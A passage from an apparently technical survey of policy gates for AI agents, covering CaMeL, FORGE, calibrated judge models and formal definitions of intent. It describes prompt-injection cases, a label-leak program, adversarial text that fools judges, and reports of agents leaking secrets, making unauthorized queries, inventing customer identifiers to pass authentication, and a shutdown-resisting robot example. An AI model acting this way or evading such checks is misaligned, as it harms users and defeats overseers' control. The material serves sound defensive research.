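where $q$ ranges over the possible outcomes and $\mathrm{div}$ is the probability that a run never reaches one, for instance because a check stopped it. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one input and 10% with the other, the left side is at most 6%. If every run finishes, the two distributions must be identical.

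### Rule C in three tool calls

Rule C bans sending personal data to unapproved recipients. With labels, the gate checks whether a text could have drawn on a customer record, so it no longer has to determine whether the text contains personal data. Suppose the firm allows only the manager and the accountant to read customer records, and the assistant makes three calls in a row.

| Call | Reader list of the result | Reader list of everything the model has read | Decision |
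|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ana Silva's customer record | Manager, accountant | Manager, accountant | Allow |
| Read Harlow's delivery schedule | Manager, accountant, Harlow | Manager, accountant | Allow |
| Email Harlow | None | Manager, accountant | Block |

The gate blocks the email because Harlow is not on the list in the third column. The same email to the accountant would pass. This check catches leaks that a search for names and phone numbers would miss, such as a paraphrase of Ana's complaint. But it also blocks "Please deliver on Friday", because the model wrote that sentence after reading Ana's record. The assistant could avoid this by emailing Harlow before opening the record.

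The labels also have to be right. If an employee has pasted Ana's phone number into the delivery schedule, the schedule's list still includes Harlow, so an assistant that has read only the schedule can send Harlow the number. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that satisfies either of their two rules, so a manager can deliberately share a restricted document if the agent has read nothing untrusted. Rule C makes no such exception, so to enforce it the firm would have to apply the permitted-flow rule alone.

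### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Once a model has read something untrusted or confidential, everything it writes afterward carries the same label. In 2023, Willison proposed using one model to plan and another, without tools, to read such text, so that the model making decisions never sees it. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined this idea with labels in a system called CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Suppose the manager asks the assistant to find the accountant's address in the latest email and send the March invoices there.

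1. A privileged model receives the manager's request, but no emails or web pages. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", mail)
send_email(to=address, attachment="march_invoices")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan line by line and makes the tool calls.
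3. At the second line, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can return only a value of the expected type, here an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. The address inherits the tags of the email it came from.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. The firm's policy might allow sending to known addresses and ask the manager to approve any other.

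An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the plan was complete before either model read the email. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison acknowledges that his original design had no defense against this, whereas CaMeL tags the address as coming from an untrusted email.

CaMeL also handles the two Ward Audit episodes correctly. If the manager asks for the email, the plan includes it, with an address the manager supplied. If the manager asks only for the opening hours, the plan contains no email, whatever text the page contains.

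Because the plan exists before any tool runs, a program can also check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through it against rules about order and completion. One example rule requires an agent handling security alerts to resolve or escalate each incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time and cannot easily express this rule. If a plan fails the check, the privileged model receives the path that broke the rule and tries again. The check treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

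### CaMeL's results and limits

Most tests of these defenses use *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks, such as managing email and bank accounts. It also has 629 cases in which an attacker tries to hijack one of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

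Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on and off, which shows what the checks and the rest of the system each contribute. Their results, summed over two models, are below.

| CaMeL's policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |
| On | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |

The fixed plan stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for that task. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. With the checks off, the separation also failed twice in the 97 pairings where the plan alone should have blocked the attack. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a loop that let the file's contents determine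 which tools the agent called.

Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons treat every blocked call as a failure, although a person could approve it. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before any consequential action, and labels can reduce these requests. On AgentDojo, basic label checks cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. A planner that knew the rules did even better. It could also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of for each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves once rather than ten times, but that one approval also covers any instruction hidden in the email.

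Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and that people who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. Planning in advance is also harder when the agent cannot predict what it will find. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer, plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

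CaMeL's labels also miss some flows. Garby and colleagues describe a leak that works like this program, in which only the balance is secret:

```
rich = True
small = True
if balance > 10000: small = False
if small: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is 20,000, the third line sets `small` to false and marks it secret. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `rich` remains true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is 5,000, the fourth line sets `rich` to false and no email goes out. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance exceeds 10,000. CaMeL updates labels only on branches the program takes, while Garby and colleagues' language stops a run that would change public state inside a branch that depends on a secret. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this leak, because the model that writes the program never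 reads the attacker's text. Still, the leak means that CaMeL's labels do not guarantee non-interference.

### Recursive rules over a record of events

Palumbo and colleagues leave the agent's design alone. Their gate, FORGE, keeps a graph of every message, tool call and tool result, with a link from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A model's output depends on all the messages it received. The firm then writes rules over the graph, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

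```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The second and fourth rules are recursive, so they follow influence through any number of steps. Suppose an agent reads an untrusted vendor document, then a sensitive internal file, and then proposes an email to an outsider. The last rule blocks the email because it depends on both. If the agent had read only one of them, the email would pass. The rules also work if one agent reads the document and passes a summary to a second agent, which writes the email. An extra link in the graph can cause the rules to block an action unnecessarily, but a missing link can cause them to miss a violation.

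In a small test, an agent instructed not to leak data emailed top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials without FORGE, and never with it. The same method can check where an approval came from. In a multi-agent system for researching drug side effects, each agent was supposed to get its supervisor's approval in the current session before querying a drug database. The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They reached the correct conclusion in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE.

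Palumbo and colleagues also compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. All three configurations below repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defense.

| Rules enforced by FORGE | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FIDES label rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
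| Provenance rules for each action | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance rules check whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its recipient or target came from an acceptable source. An agent that has read a suspicious page can therefore still send an email the user requested, which probably explains why the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks as it did under the label rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because it applies the label rules to an ordinary agent instead of the FIDES planner, which hides untrusted text to keep labels from spreading. The provenance rules still lowered the task completion rate by 21 percentage points when nobody was attacking. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful although FORGE blocked the harmful calls. Excluding those, the attack success rate under the provenance rules is 0.2%, and the remaining successes were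 in the agent's final reply, which the gate did not check.

### Asking a judge about the source

A firm could skip the tracking and ask a second model whether each action looks authorized. Ray tested whether such a judge takes any notice of the source. He took the final tool call from 123 AgentDojo tasks, 97 of them users' tasks and 26 attackers' goals, and wrote two versions of the context for each. The call, its arguments and the text of the instruction were identical in both. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from an untrusted tool result. The judge gave each version a risk score $s$, and Ray calculated the concordance:

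$$\Pr[s_{\text{unauthorized}} > s_{\text{authorized}}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s_{\text{unauthorized}} = s_{\text{authorized}}]$$

A judge that sees only the action has to give both versions the same score, so its concordance is exactly 0.5.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Unauthorized version scored higher | Tie | Authorized version scored higher | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
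| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

The instruction's source never affected the smallest judge's output and rarely affected the middle one's, but it affected the largest one's in almost every pair. The largest judge only had to rank the two versions in each pair, whereas a gate needs a cutoff that works across different actions. Its concordance of 0.967 therefore does not mean that a gate using it would stop 97% of attacks. Ray's contexts also stated the source of each instruction explicitly, so a real system would still need to track sources and supply them to the judge.

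### Authorized but wrong

Provenance can show that the manager asked for a payment, but the request may still be a mistake. A manager who misreads a spreadsheet may ask the assistant to pay the same invoice twice, and every label on that request will be "trusted". Costa and colleagues note that a model can misinterpret a request even when all the data it uses is trustworthy.

A user can also delegate a decision to an untrusted source. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent in their language whose plans may declare an untrusted value trusted when the task requires it. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attempts, both on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. When the agent could no longer declare values trusted, the attack failed, but the agent could not do the task even without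 an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this kind of attack outside the scope of what CaMeL protects against.

Finally, the content of an allowed message can mislead its reader. CaMeL's quarantined model can return a false value of the right type, and rules about where data may go do not check whether that value is true. Suppose a forged notice on a web page gives a new bank account for Harlow Print, and the manager asks the assistant to summarize the page. The assistant repeats the account number in its reply, which is allowed because the manager may read anything on a public page. If the manager then tells the assistant to pay that account, the instruction comes from a trusted source.

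## Rules that need a fallible judgement

Labels can enforce rule C, the ban on sending personal data to unapproved recipients, but they block some harmless messages and miss personal data that someone filed in the wrong place. A more precise check has to examine the text itself. A fixed pattern can find a card number, but no pattern will identify "the lady in Porto who complained after her hip operation" as personal data. The firm needs a judge for that, a classifier or language model that estimates the answer and is sometimes wrong.

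Part of rule C can still be checked exactly. A program can look up whether a recipient is on the approved list, so the gate needs the judge only for emails to other recipients.

### Misses and false blocks

The judge scores each proposed email on how likely it is to contain personal data, and the gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violating emails that the gate lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant emails that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-block rate.

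Take a judge that gives only three scores, and suppose the firm tries it on 100 emails with personal data and 100 without.

| Score | Emails with personal data | Emails without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 5 | 16 |
| Medium | 18 | 25 | 0.72 |
| Low | 2 | 70 | 0.03 |

If the gate blocks only high-scoring emails, it misses 20% of violations and wrongly stops 5% of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses 2% and wrongly stops 30%. The firm can get rates in between by blocking a random share of the medium-scoring emails. If it blocks half of them, the gate misses 11% of violations and wrongly stops 17.5% of compliant emails.

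These combinations form the judge's frontier, the lowest false-block rate available at each miss rate. Ray writes it as

$$\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta) = \min\{\Pr[\text{block} \mid \text{compliant}] : \Pr[\text{allow} \mid \text{violating}] \leq \beta\}$$

where $I$ is the information the gate has about the email, $\beta$ is the highest acceptable miss rate, and the minimum covers every rule that uses only $I$, including random ones.

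The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that the gate reaches the frontier by blocking the scores with the highest ratio first, because blocking them catches the most violations per compliant email stopped. In the table, blocking all the medium scores catches 18 violations and stops 25 compliant emails, while blocking all the low ones catches two violations and stops 70 compliant emails. A wrapper around the judge, such as a program that rescales the score or adds logic, can change only how often the gate blocks each score. The minimum already covers every such choice, so no wrapper can do better than the frontier.

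Only more information can lower it, such as a second judge or the labels on the email's sources. When Ray averaged the scores of three judges, the average separated violations from compliant cases slightly better than the best single judge did, but the gain was small enough to be chance.

The best point on the frontier depends on how common violations are. Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 emails a month to unapproved recipients and 50 of them contain personal data. Blocking only high-scoring emails lets through 10 leaks and stops about 500 harmless emails. Blocking medium-scoring emails as well lets through one leak and stops almost 3,000 harmless ones.

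### How misses add up

A low miss rate per email can still mean a high chance of a leak over a long episode. If the judge misses a share $\beta$ of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $H$ violating proposals gets through is

$$1 - (1 - \beta)^H$$

With a 1% miss rate and 100 violating proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. This figure applies to an agent that an attacker controls, or one that keeps rewording the same forbidden email. An ordinary agent mostly proposes compliant actions. If each proposal violates the rule with probability $q$, the chance becomes $1 - (1 - q\beta)^H$, where $\beta$ is the miss rate and $H$ is the number of proposals. With $q = 5\%$ and 100 proposals, it is about 5%. Even then, a firm that ran 1,000 such episodes would expect a leak in about 50 of them.

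Judges' errors are seldom independent. A judge that doesn't recognize Portuguese tax numbers will miss all of them. If all 100 emails contain the same number, the judge may catch them all or miss them all, so the chance of a leak could stay at 1%. The chance could also be much higher than the formula gives, if the misses are spread so that no episode has more than one. Without knowing how the errors are related, the firm can say only that the chance is at most $Hq\beta$. In the first case, where $q$ is 1, this bound is 100% and therefore uninformative. In the second, it is 5%.

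Compounding also makes strict targets hard to meet without stopping compliant emails. Keeping the chance of a leak below 5% over 100 violating proposals requires a miss rate of about 0.05%, if errors are independent. The judge in the table can reach that rate only by stopping 98% of compliant emails.

### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that guarantees an average miss rate, whatever the judge's scores look like. In the version Ray uses, it takes three steps for a single proposal:

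1. Collect $n$ emails that violate the rule, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate $\delta$, and calculate $k = \lfloor (n+1)\delta \rfloor$, which means rounding down.
3. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score. If $k$ is zero, block everything.

With 99 emails and a target of 5%, $k$ is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new violating email gets through only if it scores below the threshold. If the new email is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five places, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

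*CARE* (2026), which applies the method to errors in medical summaries, states the general theorem. It picks the least strict setting $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \leq \delta$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ measures the harm on example $i$ from 0 to 1. For rule C it is 1 if the gate would have let violating email $i$ through and 0 otherwise. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen email as if it were a miss.

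"Of the same kind" here means that the calibration emails and the new one must be exchangeable, so that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. This holds if they are all random draws from the same source. The condition is hard to meet for a firm that has had few real leaks, because it will probably have to write its own examples, and invented leaks may be easier to recognize than real ones. An update to the agent's model can also change how leaks are worded. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore speaks of a certificate only if exchangeability holds or the firm has recalibrated under the new conditions.

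The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have collected. With 19 examples and a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The true miss rate averages 5% across calibrations but exceeds 10% in about one in seven. The firm calibrates once and cannot tell from the certificate whether its own miss rate is that high.

### Certificates that block everything

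Even if the judge catches every calibration example, the left side of the inequality cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 violating calibration examples, and a 1% target needs at least 99. With fewer, the only setting the method can certify is to block everything, which satisfies the guarantee without using the judge.

Longer episodes need more examples. To cover $H$ proposals, Ray divides the target by $H$, which avoids assuming that errors within an episode are independent. For 20 proposals and a 5% target, each proposal gets 0.25%, and the firm needs 399 violating emails. The firm can avoid the division by calibrating on whole episodes, but then the recorded episodes must be exchangeable with future ones.

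With too little calibration data, a method that limits false alarms instead of misses may never intervene. *ConfGuard* (2026) monitors agents that predict when machines need maintenance, and calibrates on complete engine histories. A 1% limit on false alarms required histories from 99 engines, but only 50 were available, so the certified monitor never intervened.

Rare kinds of violation are especially hard to certify. Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of argument in a tool call, because an average over all arguments can hide failures in the few that matter. Recipients, accounts and similar targets made up about 12% of the arguments in their data, so an overall violation rate of 1% could mean a rate of 8% among targets. They had between 145 and 531 calibration examples of targets per model, which was enough for a 1% limit. For passwords and other credentials, they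 had at most 22. The lowest risk they could certify for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6% depending on the model, so they had to pool credentials with other high-risk arguments.

The thresholds kept violations among targets at or below 0.3%, but the score for remaining legitimate use was only 9% to 15%. These results used a detector that could consult the attacker's text, which no real gate could do.

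### Twenty-three judges on one test

Ray measured the downside of calibration with 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and a dedicated safety classifier. Each judge scored the same 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. The 97 user tasks counted as compliant and the 35 attacker goals as violations. Ray split the instructions in half 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

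At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything. A perfect judge would have got the same result, because half of 35 violations is only 17 or 18, and the minimum is 19.

The judges began to make a difference when the target was to miss at most 10% of violations. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of compliant instructions. With so few examples, its threshold was the score of the violation that looked most harmless, so a single harmless-looking violation was enough to lower it. At a 20% target, the model missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range reached 26.4%, too high to confirm that it had met the target.

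The instructions were also hard to judge because they came without context, and an attacker's goal can read like an ordinary request when nothing shows who made it. A model with 7 billion parameters did far better on a set of 60 labeled tool calls that included violations of rule C. At a 10% target, it blocked 3% of compliant calls, compared with 58% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 100% for one with half a billion. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, caught 85% of the violations in this set but only 54% of the attackers' goals in the other, with false-block rates of 9% and 10% respectively. A firm therefore has to test a judge on the kind of violation the firm needs to catch.

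The newest models in the study are about a year old. More recent ones may well have better frontiers, but they would not remove the need for violating examples.

### A blocked agent tries something else

All these error rates come from a fixed list of proposals. In use, a blocked agent receives the refusal and proposes something else, so the gate affects what the agent proposes next. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes containing attacks, once without a gate and once with each of two gates.

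| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, high threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. It did the most damage in the 560 office episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. It blocked 85% of calls there and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma-2-9B also did poorly as a gate. On the banking tasks it blocked up to 35% of calls, yet successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes.

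In a rerun of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only with the stricter gate in place, and 22 only with the lighter one. Ray takes these as proof that blocking steers agents into new violations. Some of these successes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the agent without a gate fell for 45 attacks in these episodes in the first run and 38 in the second.

Ray also has a formal argument that doesn't depend on these counts. It involves two assistants that each propose two emails per episode, and a judge that gives every email the same score. For both assistants, the first email contains personal data 20% of the time. If it goes out, the second email is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, assistant A still follows with a harmless email, but assistant B rewords the message, and the new version contains personal data half the time.

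Without a gate, the two assistants produce identical logs, and the judge has identical error rates on both. But a gate that must prevent every leak has to block the first email with either assistant, and with B it has to block the second as well. As a result, it stops an average of 0.8 harmless emails per episode with A and 1.3 with B. The firm therefore can't predict from the logs how many harmless emails the gate will stop, and has to run the agent with the gate in place to find out.

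A gate can also use information from its own refusals. In a two-step example that Ray solved exactly, a gate that stored the score of the proposal it had just blocked could hold the risk to 5% while stopping 0.55 compliant proposals per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best single fixed threshold.

How agents respond to refusals matters for hard gates too. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested two small open models on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench. The gate stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. They recovered from at most 21% of refusals, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. Some made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication step. Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it. However, the hand-written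 airline gates described earlier raised success rates. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends mainly on whether the agent can find a permitted alternative.

### When somebody wants the judge to be wrong

An attacker breaks exchangeability on purpose. Calibration covers leaks like those in the firm's examples, whereas an attacker looks for leaks that the judge scores as harmless. Suppose that by changing the text the judge reads, an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any threshold. Ray shows that a certificate for risk $\delta$ then weakens to

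$$\Pr[\text{unsafe episode}] \leq \min\{1,\ \delta + H\eta\}$$

With a 5% certificate, 20 proposals and an $\eta$ of 2%, the bound rises to 45%. Much larger effects are realistic. In one test, adding a short fixed text to what the judges read, without changing the proposed action, raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. The results for the other three were inconclusive.

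In principle the firm can compensate by calibrating to the stricter target $\delta/H - \eta$. This requires a proven upper limit on $\eta$ below $\delta/H$, and Ray lists finding such limits for reworded text as an open problem. Tests of particular attacks give only a lower limit on $\eta$. Rules A and B are unaffected because their checks don't use the judge.

### Combining uncertain facts

Rule C may depend on several uncertain facts. Converting each one to yes or no with its own cutoff discards information. For example, if one message has a 45% chance of containing a secret and another has a 25% chance, both fall below a 50% cutoff, but the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 70%.

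Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the probabilities and calculate the highest risk consistent with them. They write rules in Datalog, as FORGE does, and attach a probability to each basic fact. In their main example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the tool fails with probability 0.1. The vendor receives sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

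| Step | If all facts are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A is sensitive and redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| That happens, or B is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

The worst case in the first row occurs if the tool fails only on sensitive files. In the second row, it occurs if the two sources of risk never coincide, so their probabilities add up. A gate that blocks at a risk of 30% would stop this email if it used the worst-case figure, but would allow it if it used the figure calculated by assuming independence.

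Running the same redaction tool twice on a file does little to reduce the risk of a missed name, because a tool that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again. A 10% failure rate would fall to 1% if the two runs failed independently, but here it stays near 10%.

Finding the exact worst case requires searching every possible combination of facts, and each added fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. This relaxes the problem, so the answer can be too high but never too low, and the computing time grows manageably with the number of facts. Checking an agent's run took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

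They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 agent runs from another benchmark, with risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. It blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. A calculation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the risky shell sequences, partly because it used probabilities below their upper limits. With the upper limits, it caught 83% to 96%.

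Assuming independence can also overestimate the risk. If sensitive files tend to occur together, the chance that at least one file is sensitive is lower than it would be if they were independent. In tests where all the input files were specified as correlated in this way and the limit was 20%, only 61% of the blocks based on independence were correct, compared with 98% for the new method, which can account for known correlations.

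The perfect detection rate follows from the mathematics, since the method never underestimates the worst case. In the tests, it seldom overestimated by enough to matter, at least on small problems with randomly generated probabilities. The tests didn't measure how many real leaks it would prevent. On long runs that merge many files, the bound can climb to 100% even if each risk is small, and the gate would then block everything. The method also assumes that attackers cannot change how often the judge or the redaction tool fails, a weakness it shares with calibrated judges.

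### Whether a model should decide at all

Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, bars language models from deciding whether to allow or deny an action and leaves that decision to fixed rules. Microsoft's reasons are that outcomes should be reproducible and explainable, that a model adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds to each check, and that enforcement should not depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". Microsoft accepts that any subtle reading of text then has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the rules or review what a trial run would have blocked.

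Baracaldo agrees about rules that a program can check, but argues that a vague rule needs soft enforcement because nothing better exists. In her example about private information, she treats "Remove SSN and names" as concrete enough for pattern matching and suggests adding a probabilistic matcher for data that the patterns miss. Names are harder to match than she implies because no pattern covers them all, but a firm can at least search for the names in its own customer database.

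The two positions agree on rules A and B. Following Microsoft on rule C means replacing it with a rule that a program can check. The firm could block only card numbers and known names, which is narrower than rule C because it lets paraphrases through. Or it could hold every email to an unapproved recipient for an employee to read, which is stricter than rule C and moves the fallible judgement to a person. Either may be reasonable, but enforcing the substitute perfectly would not show that the firm had always complied with rule C.

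Some of Microsoft's objections are easier to meet than others. Servers can now make a model's output repeatable with little overhead, and a gate can block whenever its judge is unavailable, but neither makes the judge more accurate. Leaving out language models doesn't remove fallible judgement either, because a smaller classifier can be fast and repeatable and still miss cases. Microsoft's own *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) lists a "semantic intent classifier" in the policy engine as the defense against hijacked goals. It doesn't explain how this fits the decision taken a week earlier. The classifier might not be a language model, or it might only supply a fact that the fixed rules use, but either way its errors would affect what the gate allows.

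The harm a judge's errors can do depends on what the gate lets it decide. If fixed checks run first and the judge can only add refusals, its errors can't let through anything the fixed checks would have stopped. If the judge can grant exceptions, an attacker who fools it also gets past the fixed checks. Baracaldo argues that models should not handle access control, citing FragFuse, an attack that defeated all three model-based guards it was tried on. She also advises against using the agent's own model as its guard, because the same input may mislead both. Different models can share weaknesses too. In a small test, Ray used violations chosen because the judges normally caught them, and a single rewording got past two judges at once in 41% of cases.

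## Permitted actions and the intent behind them

Rule E limits the use of customer data to the purpose for which the firm collected it. Even a judge that read every email perfectly could not enforce this rule, because the same email can serve a permitted or a prohibited purpose.

### Action, outcome and intent

An action complies with a rule if the rule permits that tool call. An outcome complies if the rule permits the resulting state of affairs. An intent complies if the rule permits the outcome the agent is trying to bring about. The three kinds of compliance usually occur together, but each can occur without the other two. The following examples show this for rule C, which bans sending personal data to unapproved recipients.

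| What happens | Action | Outcome | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant emails Ana Silva's record to the accountant, an approved recipient, because the accountant's mailbox automatically forwards everything to an advertiser | Complies | Violates | Violates |
| The assistant tries to email the record to the accountant but picks the wrong address, and an outsider reads it | Violates | Violates | Complies |
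| The assistant emails the record to an advertiser, whose mail server rejects the message | Violates | Complies | Violates |

A gate that checks recipients against the approved list would allow the email to the accountant and block the other two. If the firm knew about the forwarding, it could count the advertiser as a recipient, and the gate would then block all three. Until somebody notices the forwarding, the assistant can leak records using only permitted calls. The gate also treats the wrong address and the attempted leak alike, which is fine for blocking, but the firm would want to know which one happened before deciding whether to keep using the assistant.

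### A formal definition of intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple test. An agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. To make this precise, they assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility $u$ is a number for how good a result is by the agent's own standards. Let $a$ be the action it took and $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ a set of alternatives to compare it with. The agent intends to affect the outcomes $O$ if some set $O'$ that contains $O$ satisfies

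$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \;\leq\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a',\ O' \text{ as under } a]$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ does. The right-hand side is the value of the best alternative if the outcomes in $O'$ came about anyway. If that alternative is at least as good as $a$, those outcomes were the agent's reason for choosing $a$. The larger set $O'$ allows for agents that have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

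*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) refines this definition so that an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes it can influence. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. An agent also intends the means to its goal, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to finish fetching coffee intends to stay on.

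Lawyers call this direct intent. A wider notion, indirect intent, also covers almost certain side effects, such as the loss of Alice's car.

### Two assistants with the same trace

Suppose Ana's parcel is late. Two assistants each read her order record and send her the same email, saying the parcel will arrive on Friday. Ana learns the delivery date, but the email also reminds her of the shop, and she places another order.

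The service assistant assigns a utility of 10 to Ana knowing the date and 0 to the new order. The sales assistant does the reverse. Each can either read the record and write the email, which has a utility of −1, or do nothing. These utilities describe which results each assistant's behavior favors, not whether it has feelings.

| Situation | Service assistant | Sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the email | 9 | 9 |
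| Does nothing, but Ana learns the date anyway | 10 | 0 |
| Does nothing, but Ana places the order anyway | 0 | 10 |

For the service assistant, doing nothing is better than sending the email only if Ana learns the date anyway, so it intends to inform her. For the sales assistant, doing nothing is better only if the order comes anyway, so it intends to get the order. If the firm collected order records to deliver parcels, only the service assistant complies with rule E.

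The two assistants' traces are identical. If $\tau_1 = \tau_2$, then $f(\tau_1) = f(\tau_2)$ for every function $f$, so no gate or judge that works only from the trace can tell the assistants apart, however capable it is. If the two are equally common, guesses based on the trace will be right half the time. Provenance does not help either, because it can show that the manager authorized a reply to Ana but not why the assistant sent it.

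The answer also depends on how the modeler describes the world. If the model has a single variable for "Ana receives the email", the difference between the assistants disappears, because both intend that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a case where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it into a man whose body will stop it. The person who diverts the trolley intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but also intends the death if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

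### Changing the circumstances

The two assistants would behave differently if the courier had already texted Ana the delivery date. The service assistant would have no reason to write, while the sales assistant would write anyway. Ward and colleagues turn this into a definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. Write $\Gamma(M)$ for how the agent behaves in situation $M$, and $M_O$ for the same situation with the outcomes $O$ guaranteed. Apart from a condition that excludes irrelevant outcomes, the agent intends $O$ if

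$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_O)$$

They prove that this agrees with the utility-based definition when an agent always behaves optimally and changes its behavior only when it benefits. Real models meet these conditions only approximately.

In the video game CoinRun, a coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. An agent trained on such levels ran to the end and collected the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Its record on the original levels would not have distinguished it from an agent that pursued coins. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them.

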